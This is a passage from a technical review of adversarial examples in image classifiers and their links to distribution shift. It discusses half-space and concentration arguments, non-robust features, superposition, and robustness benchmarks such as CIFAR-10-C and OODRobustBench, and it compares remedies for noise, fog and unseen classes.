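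The number of dimensions matters only for this comparison. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 from the image, closer than the error. In 3,072 dimensions, the noisy copies lie close to a sphere of radius 5.54 around the image, and most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface is close to its equator. A flat cut that removes 1% of the surface must therefore pass very near the centre. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic for linear models, but started from the model's weights instead of a measured error rate.

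Lowering the error rate in noise increases the distance to the nearest error surprisingly little. At σ = 0.1, reducing the error rate μ from one in a hundred to one in a million increases that distance only from 0.23 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculated that even with very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error was more than 5 away.

### How well networks fit the prediction

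Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some trained normally and others on noisy images, and on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially. For each test image, they estimated the noise level at which the network erred 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. A linear model would have its nearest error at a distance of 2.33 times that noise level, and most results were close to this. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

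The prediction is less accurate for single images. For one CIFAR-10 picture, the half-space prediction was 0.081, but the closest error that PGD found for the class in question was at 0.159, about twice as far. The published figures for this picture are not quite consistent, because the formula gives 0.115 for the reported error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04, while a prediction of 0.081 would correspond to a rate of about 2.1%. If the 0.21% is right, the closest error found was 1.4 times as far away as the formula predicts.

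For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the prediction erred in the other direction. Noise of σ = 0.08 made the network answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, so a flat boundary would put the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, but PGD found one at 0.189. When PGD could target any wrong class, it found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary were flat at that distance, noise would produce "indri" about 38% of the time. Either the network was already close to classifying the original photograph as an indri, or the boundary bulges towards the photograph there.

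PGD can also miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones. The formula seems good enough to explain why adversarial changes are a few tenths in size while noise of size 5 is mostly harmless, but not to predict the distance for a particular picture.

Ford and colleagues also drew flat slices through input space, each containing a clean image, an error found by adding noise and an error found by PGD. In many slices, both errors lay in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. In some others, the noise error and the PGD error were in different classes. They also averaged a large number of noise errors around one CIFAR-10 image, which cancels most of the randomness and leaves what the errors have in common. The network misclassified the averaged image, although it was only 0.33 from the clean one. PGD found an error at a distance of 0.12, and the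 formula gives 0.106 for the noise used (σ = 0.05, with an error rate of 1.7%). The averaging test is better evidence for the half-space premise than the slices are, because a slice chosen to pass through two errors can easily make them look connected.

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is an exception to this pattern. It withstands large L-infinity changes, apparently by learning to round each pixel to black or white, but in noise of σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Rounding makes the error set very unlike a half-space, so errors in noise no longer imply an error nearby. A network can therefore be more robust than an ordinary one to adversarial changes but less robust to noise, at least on images as simple as MNIST digits.

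### An inequality that needs no half-space

Nobody expects the error set of a deep network to be exactly flat, so Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that holds for an error set of any shape. Its oldest relative is about fences: of all the fields with a given area, a circular one needs the shortest fence. The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* is a counterpart for normally distributed noise. Of all the sets that noise hits with probability μ, half-spaces gain the least probability when we extend the set by a distance ε in every direction. If $x$ is a noisy copy and $d(x, E)$ is its distance to the error set, then

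$$\mathbb{P}[d(x, E) \le \varepsilon] \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon/\sigma\right)$$

Setting the right-hand side to one half shows that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% are within 0.47.

The theorem assumes nothing about the network, and it needs no assumption about photographs because the noise is exactly Gaussian by construction. But it applies to the noisy copies, not the clean image. Suppose a classifier errs on every input more than 5.71 from the clean image and on nothing closer. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies lie that far out, and a typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, so it has no adversarial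 examples in any useful sense. The half-space premise rules out this classifier but the theorem allows it, so the theorem alone can't replace the premise.

Ford and colleagues tested five networks against the inequality by running PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The median distances from the noisy images to errors were already close to the largest that the networks' error rates in noise allow. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had moved errors further from noisy images mainly by reducing the error rate in noise. Several published defences that other researchers had broken did not improve accuracy in noise, as we would expect if the defences had hidden nearby errors from gradient attacks without removing them.

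### Spheres and strings of bits

Mathematicians can prove similar results about clean data for some distributions. The proofs rely on *concentration of measure*, which means that nearly all of the probability lies close to any set that has a substantial share of it.

Gilmer and colleagues proved such a result for the two concentric spheres. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, which has a radius of 1, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

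$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1 - \mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In 500 dimensions, if the error rate is 1%, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about 0.10. The distance is greatest when the errors form a cap, the piece that a flat cut removes from the sphere. In high dimensions, even a cap covering 1% of the sphere reaches almost to the equator. The network that made no mistakes on 20 million random points also fits the bound. Its errors were 0.18 away on average, and an error rate of one in ten million would allow about 0.23.

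Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. For every network, the measured distance from the data to its errors was close to the theoretical maximum for its error rate, even though the designs ranged from one hidden layer to eight layers with 29 million parameters.

The simplest design also shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. It rotates the input, multiplies the square of each of the 500 coordinates by a weight, adds the results, and classifies the point as on the inner sphere if the total is below 1. It is perfect only if every weight is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, although more than half of its weights were outside that range. On a random point, the weights that are too high and too low balance out. An attacker moves the point towards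 an axis with a bad weight, so the other weights no longer compensate for it. Even when Gilmer and colleagues started the network with perfect weights, further training lowered the average loss but greatly raised the worst-case loss, and adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps.

Diochnos and colleagues used the error-region definition to prove the corresponding result for random strings of $n$ bits, measuring distance by the number of flipped bits. For any classifier with an error rate of 1%, fewer than 1.17√n flips are enough to raise the error rate to 50% when $n$ is large, and 2.34√n raise it to 99%. With 10,000 bits, that means 117 and 234 flips, or 1.2% and 2.3% of the string. The constant 1.17 comes from the same normal distribution. The number of 1s in a random string has a standard deviation of √n/2, and 2.33 of these is about 1.17√n.

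These are all cases of a more general theorem. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved that no classifier with a constant error rate can be robust to small changes in its inputs if those inputs come from a concentrated distribution. If errors make up a fixed share of the probability, concentration implies that at least half of all inputs are close to an error. Applying concentration again to that half shows that nearly all inputs are close to an error.

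### The gap between these distributions and photographs

Whether the theorem explains adversarial examples for photographs depends on how concentrated the distribution of photographs is. Mahloujifar and colleagues left that question open, and later evidence suggests that it is not concentrated enough.

Gilmer and colleagues had already found that an error set on MNIST could be much farther from the digits than a real network's errors are. They constructed an imaginary error set that contained 1% of the digits, with an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the digits to the set. A real network with a lower error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of 1.3. MNIST digits vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others, so an error set at the end of a high-variance direction can stay far from most digits. On the sphere, every direction has the same variance, so an error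 set can't be placed this way.

Researchers also estimated how robust an imperfect classifier could be on a given dataset. They searched for an error set that contains a fixed share of the data and has as few other inputs as possible within the perturbation budget of it. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) reports a large gap, in most settings, between the limit that concentration implies and the robustness of the best trained models. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) found a similar gap with generators that imitate MNIST and ImageNet. Prescott, Zhang and Evans improved the search in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) by using half-spaces as error sets. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L-infinity, this raised the estimate of achievable robustness from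 about 82% to above 93%.

The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench reaches 73.71% robust accuracy, well below the 93% that Prescott and colleagues estimate is possible, so concentration can account for only a small part of its failures. However, they did not build a classifier that reaches 93%, and realistic training methods may not produce a suitable error set. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that such estimates ignore the labels, which also affect the limit.

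*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tests a related theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, which assumes that each class is spread fairly evenly over the space of possible pictures. The paper estimates the volume that real classes occupy. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, it is about $e^{-0.8 \times 3072}$ of the whole space, a fraction with more than a thousand zeros after the decimal point. For classes that occupy so little of the space, the theorem guarantees nothing about changes smaller than about 28 in L2 distance, which is more than the typical distance between two images of random noise.

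Yet adversarial examples required smaller changes per pixel at higher resolutions. The mean squared change needed to fool a CLIP-based classifier on 90% of the seed pictures fell tenfold as the pictures grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. But the larger pictures have 39 times as many values, so the total L2 change rose from about 0.15 to 0.29. The paper does not determine whether the trend comes from the data, the geometry or the design of the networks.

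This gap weakens Ford and colleagues' argument less than it weakens the theorems about clean data, because Ford and colleagues measure the error rate on inputs with added noise, and that noise is Gaussian whatever photographs are like. But they still have to explain why the network makes errors on noisy inputs at all, and they can't do that with geometry.

### Features that people do not use

In separate work the same year, Ilyas and colleagues offered an answer. They argued that networks rely on *non-robust features*, patterns that help to predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply to comments on that paper in *Discussion and Author Responses*, where they contrast two possible worlds. In one, a network's sensitivity to a pattern is a bug, because the pattern has nothing to do with the classes. In the other, the pattern is useful for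 classifying ordinary pictures, and an attack works by reversing it.

Their main experiment distinguishes the two. They altered each training picture slightly so that a network gave it a chosen wrong label, and then stored the picture under that label. If the chosen label for dogs is "cat", for example, people see mislabelled dogs. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified the photographs well enough to show that it had learned something true about the classes, which it could not have learned from meaningless alterations.

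Choosing the wrong labels by a fixed rule matters because, with random labels, an attack might add a faint trace of ordinary cat features to the pictures, and the new network could learn from that. Under the fixed rule, the visible dog shape consistently goes with the label "cat", so a network that relied on shape would classify real dogs as cats. A network can therefore do well on the test only by using the small alterations. In a further experiment, the group changed only the training data, and ordinary training then produced a network with some resistance to attack. Ordinary training therefore doesn't make every network fragile regardless of the data.

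Justin Gilmer, a co-author of the noise paper, and Dan Hendrycks replied that this was a special case of something researchers on distribution shift already accepted. Models learn superficial statistics that predict the label in the training data, and they fail when those statistics change. Gilmer and Hendrycks gave an example that involved no attacker, in which networks were trained on ImageNet pictures filtered to leave only the finest detail. The pictures look plain grey to people, but the networks classified half of them correctly. Gilmer and Hendrycks concluded that we should expect adversarial examples for any model that isn't robust to noise, and that researchers should study many more kinds of change than small perturbations.

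Engstrom and colleagues agreed with most of this. They welcomed the filtered pictures as further evidence that networks use patterns people can't see, and accepted that small perturbations are a tiny part of what models should withstand. They disagreed about how the field had understood sensitivity to noise. Most researchers had treated it as a defect that better models would remove, such as a boundary too close to the data. But if the fragile patterns are useful, a model may rely on them more as it gets better at its task.

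They also denied claiming that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Preetum Nakkiran, another commenter, had constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks. New networks trained on them learned nothing useful, so these examples look like bugs rather than products of useful features. The experiments therefore establish one cause of adversarial errors but don't measure what share of the errors it explains.

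I find Gilmer and Hendrycks's generalisation attractive but too quick, because a cue can fail out of distribution yet be hard for an attacker to change, or the reverse. Position misled Geirhos and colleagues' classifier of stars and moons, but it is hard to reverse with a tiny perturbation, because moving a star changes many pixels by a lot. The fine texture of fur might identify cats in every photograph and still be easy for an attacker to overwrite. Reliance on cues that people would not use is therefore a common cause of both kinds of error only in a broad sense, since different cues can cause each.

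### Newer explanations from inside the network

Two recent papers look for the cause in how networks store information. The values at one layer of a network form a list of numbers, and researchers often treat each concept, or *feature*, as a direction in the space of such lists. If a network has more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This arrangement is called *superposition*, and the unwanted activation is called *interference*.

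Interference is harmless on most ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. But if a "cat" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features, an attacker who raises all 50 by 0.1 raises the "cat" reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. This is the same kind of sum as the one over aligned pixels, with features in place of pixel values.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, they measured superposition only indirectly. PGD attacks increased the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to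 351, while single-step FGSM attacks hardly changed it. They couldn't adjust superposition directly in that network, so how much it contributes to the network's vulnerability remains unknown.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a small linear network from the directions of its features. Projected gradient descent (PGD) found input changes almost parallel to this attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. The share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks arranged their features more similarly. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

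Superposition makes adversarial examples more like out-of-distribution inputs in one respect, because an attack combines features in ways that natural data never do, even if the picture looks ordinary. Gorton and Lewis therefore informally describe adversarial training as reducing the worst interference on out-of-distribution data. But errors on unseen classes can have the opposite cause. Li and colleagues' network confused dogs with cats because it had too few features for the new input, whereas superposition arises when a network has too many features for the available space.

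Salvatore and colleagues propose a broader common cause. In their account, the huge region that a network confidently labels "cat" contains static and also comes close to photographs of dogs. They found similar regions in CLIP. The region for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the regions for real descriptions, more than 135,000 out of 150,528.

Their mathematical model of why high dimension brings errors close to correctly classified inputs is less convincing. It treats the region as an ellipsoid and estimates its average squared distance from a random point. This is about 500 for a region with few dimensions and about 50 for one with all 3,072, which correspond to L2 distances of about 22 and 7. Adversarial changes on CIFAR-10 often have an L2 distance below 0.2. Errors that close may require high dimension, but the model doesn't explain most of the closeness.

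### Inputs from unseen classes

The half-space argument starts with a correctly classified image and adds noise that doesn't change its correct label. A house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles has no correct label, so there is no error rate μ to measure, and the formula cannot predict how confident the network will be. The argument therefore covers at most part of covariate shift. A new camera-trap site changes the background, light and angle together, and fog lightens the whole picture consistently, so neither is random noise around a familiar image. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved performance on noisy images but worsened it on foggy ones.

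The isoperimetric inequality holds for any set, so it also applies to the set of inputs that an OOD detector accepts. If a detector accepts 1% of the noisy copies of a picture of a house number at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an input it accepts. This helps explain why small changes can make a detector accept unfamiliar pictures, as in the attacks by Sehwag and colleagues. It doesn't explain why detectors accept so many unaltered pictures that are unfamiliar.

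A linear score produces both a flat boundary near the data and, as Hein and colleagues proved, ever higher confidence far away. But designers can change one behaviour without the other. Dividing all of a network's scores by 10 lowers its confidence on house numbers, and on familiar pictures too, but every adversarial example keeps the same wrong label at the same distance from the original input.

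## Whether a remedy for one kind of error carries over to the other

If adversarial errors and errors under distribution shift share a cause, a remedy that removes the cause should reduce both. Ford and colleagues predicted that a method that moves errors further from clean images should also improve accuracy on images with random noise, and that training on such noise should make a network harder to attack. A remedy that reduces only one kind of error would not rule out a shared cause, because it could suppress one effect of that cause and leave the other in place.

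### Adversarial training on damaged pictures

Ford and colleagues tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with the same kinds of artificial corruption as ImageNet-C. The network did much better than an ordinary one on images with noise and several kinds of blur, but much worse on images with fog or low contrast.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared more training methods on the same test. One network trained on pictures with added random noise. Another used AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, from which they removed changes of brightness and contrast because the test contains them. This table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five levels of severity:

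| Pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3 | 87.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| Average of 15 kinds of damage | 77.3 | 81.0 | 82.9 | 86.1 |

Part of the loss in fog is the usual cost of adversarial training, which lowered accuracy on undamaged pictures by nine percentage points. But the gap widens as the damage gets worse. In Ford and colleagues' results, the adversarially trained network was 8 points behind the ordinary one in the lightest fog and 32 points behind in the thickest (44.2% against 76.6%). At the lowest contrast, the ordinary network scored 85.7% and the adversarially trained one 55.3%. (These last two figures sometimes appear in print as results for fog.)

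Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how we average the results. It raised mean accuracy on damaged pictures from 77.3% to 81.0%. The usual summary for this test, the *mean corruption error*, divides a network's error on each kind of damage by an ordinary network's error and averages the ratios. Adversarial training cut the error on pictures with shot noise from 32.3% to 17.3%, a ratio of 0.53, but raised the error on pictures with fog from 10.0% to 27.4%, or 2.73. The average ratio over all 15 kinds of damage was 1.08, so the network got slightly worse by this measure.

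Newer variants of adversarial training differ little on CIFAR-10-C. *Generalist++* (2025) lists six existing forms whose accuracy with a small network ranged from 72.6% to 75.9%. They differed more on damaged CIFAR-100 pictures, which have 100 classes. A method called SCORE reached only 19.6% there, compared with 41.4% for plain adversarial training.

### Why noise improves and fog gets worse

Yin and colleagues explained the pattern by splitting pictures into waves of different frequencies. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, like a sky that gets brighter towards the horizon, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next, like grain. Natural photographs are strongest at low frequencies, but random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it obscures fine detail first. Fog and contrast changes act mainly on the low frequencies.

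One hypothesis is that noise training and adversarial training both teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse patterns. The network would then make fewer errors when fine detail is damaged, but would have less other information to use when coarse patterns are damaged.

To test this, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each wave with an L2 norm of 4. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two networks withstood high frequencies far better and the lowest ones slightly worse. When the added noise was random and confined to a narrow band of low frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

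A further experiment is more persuasive because it produced the same trade-off without noise or attacks in training. The network was trained behind a filter that removed high frequencies, and so fine detail, from every picture. It was 87.7% accurate in glass blur, compared with 56.8% for the ordinary network, but 81.9% accurate in fog, compared with 90.0%.

The frequency account works less well as a guide to training. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", random patterns with the same average strength as fog at each frequency, and trained a network on pictures with this noise added. The network withstood low-frequency waves better, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of the information in a photograph. The training may also have failed because fog noise copies the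 strength of each wave in fog but not how the waves combine.

Adversarial changes are not limited to high frequencies either. PGD's changes were spread across all frequencies for the ordinary network, but concentrated in the low ones for the adversarially trained network. The search exploits whatever the network still relies on. Defences that compress a picture to remove fine detail therefore leave the lower frequencies open to attack.

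### Attacks on shifted pictures

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined the two problems by attacking damaged pictures and pictures of the same classes from other sources. It evaluated 706 networks, most of them trained adversarially. For CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity attacks, accuracy under attack was on average 18 percentage points lower on these pictures than on ordinary ones. For ImageNet networks the drop was 27 points.

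Networks that were more robust on ordinary pictures were usually more robust on shifted ones too, and the relation was close to a straight line. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the line had a slope of 0.64 and an intercept of −6.3 for pictures from other sources, and 0.79 and −4.2 for damaged pictures. If these lines continued, a network with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary pictures would reach

$$0.64 \times 100 - 6.3 = 57.7\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.79 \times 100 - 4.2 = 74.8\%$$

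on the two kinds of shifted pictures, or about 66% on average. The corresponding ceiling for ImageNet was 43%. In ImageNet fog the slope was only about 0.1, so ten extra points of robust accuracy on ordinary pictures brought one extra point in fog.

The ceilings are speculative because the calculation extends the line to 100%, while the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the study scored 71%. The slopes are better supported, and they show that robustness against attacks does carry over to new surroundings, with a loss that grows as the network improves.

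One adversarially trained network lost 46 percentage points of robust accuracy when the pictures contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. This is surprising because Ford and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect noise to be the easiest shift for such a network. However, adversarial training made accuracy in noise more predictable. Accuracy on clean pictures explained about 80% of the variation in accuracy in Gaussian noise among adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and almost none among ordinarily trained ones.

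Li and colleagues also changed the attack while keeping the pictures the same. Robustness to small L-infinity changes correlated with robustness to larger ones and to L2 changes, but had almost no relation to robustness against an attack that warps the picture slightly.

A warped picture and a picture with altered pixel values are both adversarial examples under the usual definition, yet a remedy for one hardly helps with the other. This weakens transfer as a test of whether errors differ in kind. If adversarial training doesn't reduce errors in fog, the reason might only be that it is a narrow remedy, so the failure doesn't prove that those errors belong to a different category.

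### Misleading cues

Adversarial training discourages a network from using features that a small change can reverse, but these may not be the features that fail under distribution shift. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) notes that features of medical images that are fragile under tiny adversarial changes are not necessarily brittle under blur or a change of contrast. Conversely, adversarial training does little to discourage a network from using grass to recognise cows, because an attacker would need a large change to remove the grass.

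Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found in 2022 that adversarial training can even increase a network's reliance on *spurious* features, such as grass, which go with the label in most training pictures but don't determine it. It did so with L1 and L2 budgets, and with L-infinity budgets when the spurious feature varied on a larger scale than the *core* feature, the one that always matches the label.

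Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when this harm occurs and when it reverses. In their model, each input has a core feature and a spurious one that agrees with the label with probability ζ. Each feature forms two bell-shaped clusters, and its *separability* measures how far apart the clusters are relative to their width. They trained a linear classifier, used its gradients to perturb all the training data, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They tested both on data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only half the time.

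A rough calculation shows why the outcome can go either way. Suppose both features have a standard deviation of 1 within each cluster. Let the core feature average $\mu_1$ in the direction of the correct label, and let the spurious feature have size $\mu_2$, pointing the right way with probability ζ. Its average in the correct direction is then $(2\zeta - 1)\mu_2$. An L-infinity attack moves both features by the same ε towards the wrong label, so it removes a larger share of whichever average is smaller. With ε = 0.1:

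| Case | Core average | Spurious average | Share of core removed | Share of spurious removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0.6, both features of size 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10% | 50% |
| ζ = 0.95, core 3 and spurious 1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3% | 11% |
| ζ = 0.95, core 1 and spurious 3 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 10% | 4% |

In the first two cases, the perturbation makes the spurious feature relatively less useful, so training on perturbed data should shift weight to the core feature. In the third, the perturbation makes the spurious feature relatively more useful, so training should shift weight toward it.

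Wang and colleagues' results follow this pattern. When the spurious feature was easier to separate and the correlation was strong, L2 and L-infinity perturbations lowered accuracy on the balanced data. L-infinity perturbations raised that accuracy when the correlation was moderate, over a wide range of separabilities, and also when the correlation was strong but the core feature was easier to separate. Standard adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbation at each step, gave similar results.

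All these experiments used linear classifiers on artificial data with two numbers per input. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real pictures, so nobody can yet tell which case applies to a given collection of photographs. But the result rules out a general claim that adversarial training either cures or worsens reliance on misleading cues.

### Remedies for shift, tested under attack

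Ford and colleagues report that training on noise helps moderately against attacks, but less than adversarial training does. Earlier results seem to conflict on the size of the benefit. Goodfellow and colleagues found almost none on MNIST, while Kindermans and Staats found a very large one on their drawings.

Much of this is probably due to how strong the noise was relative to the attack. In a linear model with equal weights, noise like Goodfellow and colleagues' would typically move the score one twenty-eighth as far as their attack would. For Kindermans and Staats, the noise would typically move it about half as far as the attack.

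Gains from noise training can also be narrow. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise, which raised its average accuracy on noisy pictures from 40.3% to 67.5%. When the noisy pictures had been saved as JPEG files, which alters the noise in ways people can hardly see, accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%. The network had evidently learned to handle one particular kind of noise.

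More varied training gives broader protection against damage. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment improved on ordinary training for every kind of damage they tested except pixelation. They also trained networks on all but one of the kinds of damage they could reproduce, then tested each network on the missing kind. These networks were more accurate than ordinarily trained ones on 12 of the 13 kinds tested, although some kinds, such as shot noise and speckle noise, closely resemble each other.

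This protection does not extend to attacks. Li and colleagues evaluated CARD-Deck and PLAT, two leading methods on RobustBench's separate ranking for damaged pictures. The table compares them with the adversarially trained network that had the highest robust accuracy on ordinary pictures. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10, and attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, shifted pictures | Robust accuracy, ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy, shifted pictures |
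|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.56 | 83.54 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| PLAT | 94.75 | 80.39 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial | 93.25 | 76.04 | 70.76 | 44.49 |

The half-space formula in Ford and colleagues' argument suggests why good results on damaged pictures bring so little adversarial robustness. A change of 8/255 per value can move a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 1.74 in L2. If the nearest errors lay beyond a flat boundary at that distance, noise of σ = 0.1 would cause an error less than once in 10⁶⁰ tries. No ordinary test on damaged pictures can distinguish such a network from one that errs once in a million tries, whose nearest error would be only 0.48 away. So a remedy can nearly eliminate errors in noise without removing adversarial errors, even if both kinds have the same geometry.

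Combining the two remedies is difficult. Li and colleagues tested a method that trained on several kinds of attack and treated each as a separate environment, using a technique designed for distribution shift. Its robust accuracy on shifted pictures was 26.2%, compared with 30.2% for plain adversarial training on a network of the same design. They still consider the general idea promising and suggest using different groups of pictures, rather than different attacks, as the environments.

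More data and larger networks help when training includes attacks. Extra training images, real or generated, and newer designs such as vision transformers raised robust accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images. Larger networks also became more robust to attacks not used in training, but much less than one would expect from their gains against familiar attacks.

CLIP, which was pretrained on an enormous collection of pictures and text without adversarial training, detected unfamiliar pictures well in Fort's experiment, but not after tiny adversarial changes. The success of such models under distribution shift is also hard to interpret. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that pictures collected from the web already include noise, blur and probably every other realistic kind of damage. ImageNet-C is no longer out of distribution for a model trained on them, so the paper introduces six highly artificial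 kinds of damage that such models are unlikely to have seen.

### Training for low confidence on noise

The remedies so far are meant to make the network give the right label. For inputs with no right label, the aim is to make the network less confident. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become highly confident far from the data, and proposed two training methods to counter this.

The simpler one adds noise images to each batch and penalises the network's highest class probability on them. Half of the noise images are training pictures with their pixels shuffled, and half are random values. Hein and colleagues blur both kinds so that they contain some larger patches, then stretch the contrast again. The second method borrows the inner search of adversarial training. It looks for the point near each noise image where the network is most confident, and penalises the confidence there:

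$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \max_k \log p_k(u)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on training pictures, $z$ is a noise image, and $p_k(u)$ is the probability of class $k$ at the nearby point $u$. Hein and colleagues used ε = 0.3. This is a large change, but it does no harm here because a noise image altered that much still looks like noise. Setting ε to 0 gives the simpler method.

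The next table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks. "Noise after a search" means noise images altered within the same ε to make the trained network as confident as possible.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Penalty at noise images | Penalty at worst nearby points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
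| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise after a search | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Adversarial examples | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The simpler penalty lowers the model's confidence on noise to 0.10, the minimum possible with ten classes, but a search still finds nearby inputs that the model classifies with very high confidence. Random and searched-for changes therefore have different effects far from the data too, and training on random examples is as inadequate there as it is near photographs.

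Neither penalty lowers accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Both carry over well to pictures of house numbers, which neither network saw in training, but not at all to the objects in CIFAR-100, which look much more like CIFAR-10's pictures. The remedy works on inputs that look more like noise than like the training data, so it doesn't work on unseen classes that are similar to the training classes.

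The effect on adversarial examples is more surprising, because the network never trained on any. Hein and colleagues had hoped for some improvement because adversarial examples usually lie off the data manifold, but they still found the result partly unexpected, since these examples are so close to real pictures. With the second penalty, the CIFAR-10 network was more confident in an ordinary picture than in an adversarial one in 51% of pairs, up from 3% but only about what guessing would give. The share rose from under 1% to 78% on SVHN, and from 1% to 27% on CIFAR-100.

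These figures measure only the network's confidence. It can still give an adversarial example the wrong label with a confidence of 0.63, so the improvement helps only if low-confidence answers are rejected. The search was also designed to find any wrong answer, and one designed to find wrong answers with high confidence might do better. However, the attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN changed each value by up to 0.1, over three times the usual limit.

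The second penalty makes the overconfidence that the theorem predicts appear farther from the data, but doesn't prevent it. To make the CIFAR-10 network 99.9% confident on random noise, Hein and colleagues had to multiply the noise by a median factor of 45.3, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary network. After they clipped the values to the valid range for images, only 3.4% of these inputs still got more than 95% confidence. On SVHN, about half still did.

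### One detector for several kinds of error

Detection is easier than classification because a detector only has to flag unreliable answers. *TASTE* observes that detectors based on confidence or density perform poorly on adversarial examples, so a detector for both kinds of error needs other information.

In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard trained a linear classifier on the values in a network's last hidden layer together with its class probabilities, sorted from highest to lowest. The classifier had to separate correctly classified pictures from four kinds of failure: unseen classes, damaged pictures, adversarial examples and ordinary mistakes. They included damaged and attacked pictures only if the network had misclassified them. Given pairs of one correctly classified picture and one failure, the detector ranked 97.3% correctly on CIFAR-10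 and 94.1% on ImageNet.

A flat boundary in the space of internal features is therefore enough to separate all four kinds of failure from correct answers. But the detector was trained on examples of every kind, so this doesn't show that learning to recognise one kind helps with another. The attacks were also designed to fool only the classifier, not the detector, and two of the four were set to accept a wrong answer however low its confidence. Such an attack can stop just past the decision boundary, where two classes have nearly equal probabilities, and this would be visible in the sorted probabilities. Gorbett and Blanchard expect an attack on the hidden features to defeat their detector, and mention an earlier detector that such an attack defeated.

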